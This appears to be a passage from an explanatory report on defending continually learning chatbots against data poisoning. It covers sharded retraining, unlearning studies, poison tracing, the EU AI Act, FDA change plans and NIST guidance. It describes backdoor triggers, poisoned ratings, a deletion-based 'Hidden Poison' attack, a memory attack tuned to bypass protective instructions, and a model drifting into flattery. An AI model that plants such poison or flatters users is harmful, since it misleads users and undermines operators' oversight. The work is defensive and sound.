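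1. Divide the training data into separate groups, called shards, so that each example is in only one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data in slices and save the model before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
5. To remove an example, go back to the version saved before its slice and retrain only that shard's model from there.

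With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining at removing eight examples from a model trained on shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast at removing 18 examples from a model that reads house numbers. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each shard's model had too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points.

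Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who want their data deleted, and they explicitly left poisoning aside. A few lines of arithmetic show why an attack is harder to deal with. If K bad examples fall at random into S shards, the average number of shards to retrain is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K]

| Bad examples | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 6.7 |
| 18 | 12.1 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
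| 250 | 20 |

This fits the paper's finding that sharding saves time only with fewer than about three deletions per shard. The poisoning attacks on language models typically used hundreds of examples, which would reach every shard.

The operator can reduce the number of shards it must retrain by grouping the examples it may have to remove, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest for deletion requests. Keeping each account's data in one shard would help against an attacker who uses one account. Forty fake accounts assigned to shards at random would still reach about 17 of the 20, so keeping all new accounts together would be better.

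Sorting the slices by date would also help, because recent poison would then be in the last few slices. Repair would mean rolling back the model and retraining it on the clean later data. This part of the method suits a chatbot well, but running 20 separate language models for every request would be expensive, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote on 20 differently worded answers.

### Approximate unlearning

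Because full retraining takes so much computing power, researchers have developed unlearning methods that adjust the existing weights instead. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods under favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. For a large language model, even 10% would be a large amount of computing power.

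The experiments used an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures and a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy. Others made the classifier mislabel one chosen picture or made GPT-2 misjudge reviews containing a trigger word. In the main tests, poisoned examples made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

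The table gives the image classifier's accuracy after the attack on general accuracy, with each method using its full 10% budget.

| Model | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which moves away from the old model on the poison only | 85.5% | 84.2% |
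| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses training on the poison | 10% | 10% |

Further training on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy, but three of the methods left the model worse than no repair at all. Guessing among ten types of picture would give an accuracy of 10%. The paper's text says that SCRUB completely failed against this attack, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery shown in its table.

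The simple method that did best here usually failed against the attack on a single picture, even though general accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of some poison in the image classifier but didn't help GPT-2 in the same way. No method matched retraining across all the attacks, and the paper concludes that unlearning methods are not yet ready for practical use.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that a common check on unlearning gives false reassurance. The check measures whether the model still does suspiciously well on the deleted examples, and most of the methods passed. For a more sensitive test, the team added random noise to some training examples, recorded it, and measured whether the model's response to each example still correlated with the noise after unlearning. Some correlation remained for every method, which showed that traces of the deleted data were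 still in the model.

The team suggests two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples seem to move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so reversing their effect takes more training than the budget allows. They also seem to move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more clean training doesn't move them back. The team tested these ideas only on much simpler models, but the second would explain why large amounts of clean data often fail to remove a backdoor.

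Later tests have had more mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the operator knew every poisoned picture, up to 5,000 in a training set of 50,000. Most methods removed a backdoor, but several failed when the attack had simply given pictures the wrong labels. One method no longer preserved accuracy when the number of wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. These attacks were simpler than some in the 2024 study, so the better results for backdoors don't overturn that study's findings. Both studies used small models, and neither tested a chatbot that had learned from poisoned ratings.

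### When some of the poison is still hidden

Operators rarely find every bad example, and even retraining from scratch can fail if some remain. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a small patch of white pixels to 500 of 50,000 training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. They then deleted some of these pictures and retrained the model from scratch. Retraining did not weaken the backdoor until they had deleted at least 80% of the poisoned pictures.

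If an attack depends on the number of bad examples, deleting most of them can still leave enough for it to work. Finding 79% of 500 poisoned pictures left 105 in place, which were enough to teach the model the trigger again. Similarly, if about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, as Souly and colleagues found, then deleting 600 of 1,000 poisoned documents leaves 400, which is still more than enough. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retraining, and adds that the task gets harder as the share of poisoned data identified falls.

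Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better when only some of the poisoned data was known. It finds the weights that matter far more to the known poisoned examples than to the other data, and shrinks them. It removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned pictures. This works because a trigger seems to depend on a few unusual weights, which are the same for the known and hidden examples.

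The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely in another test, where the team had swapped the labels of many cats and dogs. That error seemed to be spread over many weights, so there was no small group to shrink. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes an improved version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% but did not solve the problem with swapped labels.

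A planted falsehood in a chatbot might behave like either of these cases. A rare trigger phrase resembles the white patch, while a general tendency to flatter users probably resembles the confused cats and dogs. A method that removes one may not remove the other.

### Tracing a failure to its source

An operator that has seen only one bad answer can try to work back to the examples that caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that starts from a single wrong answer and gradually eliminates innocent training data:

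1. Estimate how each training example affects the weights, and sort the examples into two groups with similar effects.
2. Make the model approximately unlearn one group.
3. Check whether the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer. If it is, that group is probably innocent, so set it aside.
4. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no more can be set aside.

The method assumes that removing poisoned data weakens an attack, while removing clean data does not. It needs only rough unlearning, because the aim is to compare two groups of data rather than produce a repaired model.

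Shan and colleagues tested this tracing method on image and malware classifiers with six types of attack. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. Tracing took between two minutes and three and a half hours. An older method, which estimates the influence of each example separately, scored below 69% on both measures for a small image classifier. On ImageNet, the older method had not finished after 15 days.

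These results are good enough to make retraining worthwhile. In one test, the method found 98.9% of the 5,000 poisoned pictures in a set of 50,000. About 55 of the poisoned pictures, or 1.1%, would have remained, far below the 20% at which retraining failed in Goel and colleagues' experiment. For one of the attacks, the team also checked the examples the method had missed and found that they contributed very little. Attackers who knew about the method and tried to evade it reduced its accuracy by less than 4%.

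The method requires the full training data, which an operator won't have if it deletes its logs for privacy. It also has to start from a clear failure. A misread road sign is easy to identify, but a chatbot's slightly biased recommendation may not be. Shan and colleagues did not test language models. *Delta-Influence* (2024) proposes another way to trace poisoned training data, starting from as little as one affected example, and then retrain without that data.

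For a public system, finding the account behind a bad rating may be more useful than finding the rating, because the operator can then review everything else the account sent. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for systems in which many devices help train one shared model. The method searches for the malicious participants after an attack has succeeded. To do this with ratings, an operator has to record which account supplied each one. It should also allow an appeal before banning anyone, since even an accurate method sometimes flags innocent people.

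Attackers can also exploit the removal process. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who submits poison together with other examples that cancel its effect, so the model appears normal. The attacker then asks the company to delete the cancelling examples, and the poison takes effect. A company should therefore test a model after honouring deletion requests, as it would after any other update.

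### Choosing a repair

If the operator knows all the bad examples, the choice of repair depends mainly on when they entered the training data. If they are recent, the operator can restore the last version trained without them and retrain it on the clean part of the later data. If they are months old, a rollback would lose too much, so it makes more sense to leave them out of the next full retraining and use further training or a filter until then. Approximate unlearning could also serve as a temporary fix, but the operator should test it by repeating the actual attack instead of relying on a general accuracy score.

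When the operator knows only some of the bad examples, it should use them to look for more from the same accounts, on the same subject or with the same unusual phrase. It can then delete the whole group without confirming that each example is bad. Suppose it has found 300 false ratings about one company, and 2,000 of the million ratings in its logs are about that company. Deleting all 2,000 would remove 0.2% of the data, probably including the false ratings it hasn't found. The chatbot would lose some honest feedback about the company, but that does much less harm than leaving enough false ratings to restore the false claim. This approach works less well for a backdoor whose trigger the operator doesn't know, because the remaining examples could be about anything.

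If the operator knows only the symptom but has kept the data, tracing may reveal some of the examples that caused it. Otherwise, the operator can restore the latest version that doesn't show the fault and stop the system learning from new ratings on the subject while it investigates. The operator can't be sure that this version is clean, because an attacker may have planted several faults at different times. It is therefore worth keeping a version that has never learned from the public's ratings and so can't have been poisoned through them, even though restoring it would discard everything the system has learned from those ratings.

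Sometimes every recent version has the fault. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, for example, the version it restored was also too flattering. In such cases the operator has to train the fault out, using counterexamples to prevent overcorrection, and check after every later update that the fault hasn't returned.

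## Rules and practices for public deployment

Operators mostly decide for themselves whether to filter ratings, test updates or keep old checkpoints. The law requires such measures mainly for systems whose mistakes could deprive someone of a job or loan, or harm their health. The most detailed rules on learning after release are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, and in the United States' rules for medical devices. Neither set of rules covers most public chatbots, though their operators could adopt some of the methods.

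### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are products that EU law already requires an outside body to check, or safety-related parts of such products. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan.

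Most public chatbots are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. *Risk levels*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots, spam filters and personalised product suggestions among the applications that pose no particular risk and face few rules or none. People have manipulated all three, but the Act classifies a system by its purpose, not by how easily the public can change it.

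General-purpose assistants are a harder case. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) discusses tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot and concludes that the draft effectively presumes broadly marketed assistants to be high-risk. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

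A company can also make a chatbot high-risk by changing its purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, gives the example of a firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chatbot. That firm takes on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system, even if it never changes the model's weights.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026 only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing the Parliament keeps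 up to date.

Systems on sale before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether months of learning from users would count as such a change.

### Feedback loops and poisoning

Article 15 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible, and to mitigate any that remain. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, describes these loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

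A recruitment tool might rank applicants and then learn from the employer's hiring decisions. If it wrongly ranks graduates of one college near the bottom, few of them get interviews, so the tool gets few examples that could correct the mistake.

The same article requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. This requirement covers filtering, monitoring and repair, but the article sets no figure for how much poisoning a system must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

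The wording also fits some problems poorly. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", but someone who gives a false answer a thumbs-up is using a button the operator provided, so they may not count as unauthorised. A campaign with fake accounts would fit the rule more easily. Sincere users who reward flattery are not attacking the system, so only the part on feedback loops could apply, and only if a court accepted that flattery is a form of bias.

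The 2026 amendment links Article 15 to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of that act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change covers only cybersecurity, so the duty to control feedback loops appears to remain.

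Another change helps operators check their filters for bias, such as wrongly excluding speakers of a minority dialect. These checks may require data about ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The new Article 4a allows providers of any AI system to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, and it mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The provider must first show that anonymised or synthetic data would not work, and must delete the data after correcting the bias. Article 4a does not require providers to run these checks.

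### Planned changes and monitoring

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* page includes an exception for systems that keep learning, because reassessing them after every update would make continual learning impractical. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

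Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool plans to retrain it every month on the past year's applications, and commits to keeping the error rate for each group of applicants within two percentage points of the original. The plan allows an update that leaves one group's error rate one point above the original, but not five. Because the limit is always measured against the original version, small monthly increases can't add up to more than two points.

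CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. This is the exception's main weakness, because a plan that allows almost any change gives people no protection. For most purposes in Annex III, providers also carry out the assessment without an outside body, so a vague plan might go unnoticed until an authority investigates.

CERRE lists training on new human feedback, replacing filters and unlearning among the changes that may affect compliance. An operator that rushes to remove the influence of poisoned ratings could therefore need a new assessment for the repair, just as it could for an update. It would do better to include likely repairs, and the tests they must pass, in the original plan.

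Even a well-planned update to one AI system can cause problems in another that relies on it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient afterwards. An update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores that mean something different from those it was tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

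Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor a high-risk system after sale by actively collecting, documenting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024). An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights, but a planted falsehood about a new phone would rarely qualify.

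The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The amendment did not postpone Articles 43 and 72, but they have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar but more specific method. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the maker of a medical device can ask the agency to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts:

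- **The planned changes.** The maker describes each one, including whether software or staff will carry it out and whether every device will change in the same way.
- **The method.** The maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and what results the update must achieve.
- **The effects.** The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, both separately and in combination.

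OpenAI's GPT-4o update is an example of why the combination matters.

Once the FDA has authorised a maker's plan for updating a medical device, the maker can release the changes covered by the plan without a new review, provided that the maker follows the plan's method and the updates pass its tests. For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from newer scanners if the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The maker could not use that plan to make the software detect a different disease, because the device has to keep its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

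The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, so a device that learns continuously could in principle qualify. But there is no well-documented case of the FDA authorising one that changes itself in routine use without its maker testing each version. In 2019 the agency wrote that the AI devices it had authorised typically used algorithms locked before sale. One early change plan was for Caption Guidance, software authorised in 2020 that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Having a plan doesn't mean that a device learns from its patients by itself, though, and public summaries often give few details of what a plan allows.

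The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the EU's AI Act and medical device rules together apply to devices that continue to learn.

A chatbot company could adopt such a plan voluntarily, but it would be harder to write than one for tumour detection, where a tumour is either present or not. A chatbot answers questions on every subject, and many of its answers have no agreed standard. The company could still set limits for what it can measure, such as how often the chatbot refuses dangerous requests or agrees with a user's false statement, and have a person review any update that falls outside them.

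### What NIST advises about poisoning

NIST's AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al., 2025) is a voluntary guide. It classifies poisoning attacks partly by the attacker's aim. Availability attacks make a model worse overall, targeted attacks change its answers to a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks rely on a trigger. The guide also covers model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself.

This division helps an operator choose a defence. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy, so ordinary monitoring can reveal it, and the operator can clean the training data or use a training method that limits the effect of unusual examples. The guide treats targeted attacks as much harder to stop. It recommends controlling access to the training data and recording where the data came from. It also discusses differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect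 the model but usually makes the model less accurate.

For text collected from the web, the guide describes publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. This reveals when an attacker has replaced a web page after the developer approved it. It does little to protect a chatbot's ratings, because a rating that was false when submitted will still match its hash.

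The guide acknowledges that all these defences have limits. Many have no mathematical guarantee, and some that looked strong failed once attackers adapted to them. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy or fairness. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat poisoning as a risk that organisations must manage and partly accept, which is realistic for a public system that anyone can rate.

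### Four choices for an operator

Operators can also reduce the risk through the way they deploy a system. Each of the following choices gives up something useful.

| Safer choice | Risk reduced | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from invited users, not everyone | Trolls and fake accounts | Volume and variety of feedback |
| Apply lessons to one user, not all | One person's bad lesson reaching others | Useful lessons that everyone could share |
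| Update in reviewed batches, not continuously | Bad lessons going live within hours | Quick fixes and fresh knowledge |
| Announce each update, not change silently | Users relying on behaviour that has changed | Secrecy about when lessons take effect |

Inviting users works best if invitations are hard to fake. Suppose a company allows each account ten ratings per subject, and an attack needs 250 ratings. The attacker then needs 25 accounts, which are easy to get on an open website but hard to get if every account must belong to someone who has been a customer for several years. But the company would then hear less from newcomers and from speakers of less common languages. Invited users will also miss some attacks, and Microsoft argued after Tay that some mistakes have to happen in public. Nor does inviting users prevent drift, because sincere feedback can cause it, as when trial users liked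 the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE finds that high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, while general-purpose models seem to have none. It is therefore unclear whether showing a new version to a random group, to volunteers or to selected business customers already counts as releasing it.

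Keeping what a chatbot learns from each user separate contains an attack almost completely, but it makes the system harder to inspect. A company can test one shared model thoroughly, but not millions of personal versions. A chatbot that learns from one lonely or angry person could become more and more agreeable to that person, and nobody else would see it happen. Personal learning is therefore safer for preferences such as short answers than for how the chatbot handles a user's beliefs or medical worries.

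The usual objection to reviewed batches is that they leave known faults in place for longer. Suppose a typical update fixes a fault in one of every 1,000 answers, and review delays it by two days. The delay adds 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 days' worth of bad answers. Suppose also that one update in 50 contains a hidden fault that review would catch, and that without review it would spoil 1% of answers for ten days before somebody noticed. Review then prevents an average of 0.02 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.002 days' worth of bad answers per update, the same amount that the delay adds. If hidden faults took longer than ten days to notice, review would prevent more bad answers than it adds.

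| Time to notice a fault without review | Cost of the delay | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Ten days | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Thirty days | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The figures are invented and based on the assumptions that all bad answers do equal harm and that review catches every hidden fault. If review catches only half of those faults, it prevents half as much harm. Still, the figures suggest that review is worthwhile mainly where hidden faults take days or weeks to surface, as with personal advice.

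An operator can also reduce the burden of review by treating urgent fixes differently from routine updates. Restoring an old checkpoint, deleting a false memory or changing the instructions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, doesn't require new training, so these fixes can go ahead after a short check. The check is still necessary because changed instructions also caused Grok's failures. Under a plan like the FDA's, most of the review for routine updates happens in advance, so an update within the agreed limits only has to pass its tests.

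Announcing updates lets users and outside researchers connect a change in behaviour with its cause. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes. A company that updates its chatbot several times a day would have to publish more notices than most people would read. It could instead log every update publicly and write a notice only when its tests show that the chatbot's behaviour has noticeably changed.

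Publishing the date of each update in a release note helps honest users more than it helps attackers. Companies can fairly object that attackers who have submitted false ratings can use the date to learn when those ratings might have taken effect. But attackers can find this out anyway by asking the chatbot about the planted claim every day, whereas ordinary users have no reason to run such tests.

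The objection is much stronger for details of the defences. Pulipaka and colleagues' attack on an assistant's memory, for example, worked far better once they designed it around the instructions that protected that memory. A company should therefore announce what has changed in the chatbot's behaviour and what problems remain, but share its filter settings and alarm thresholds only with its own staff and independent auditors. It should also test those defences against people who know how they work, since secrets leak and a patient attacker can discover a threshold by trial and error.
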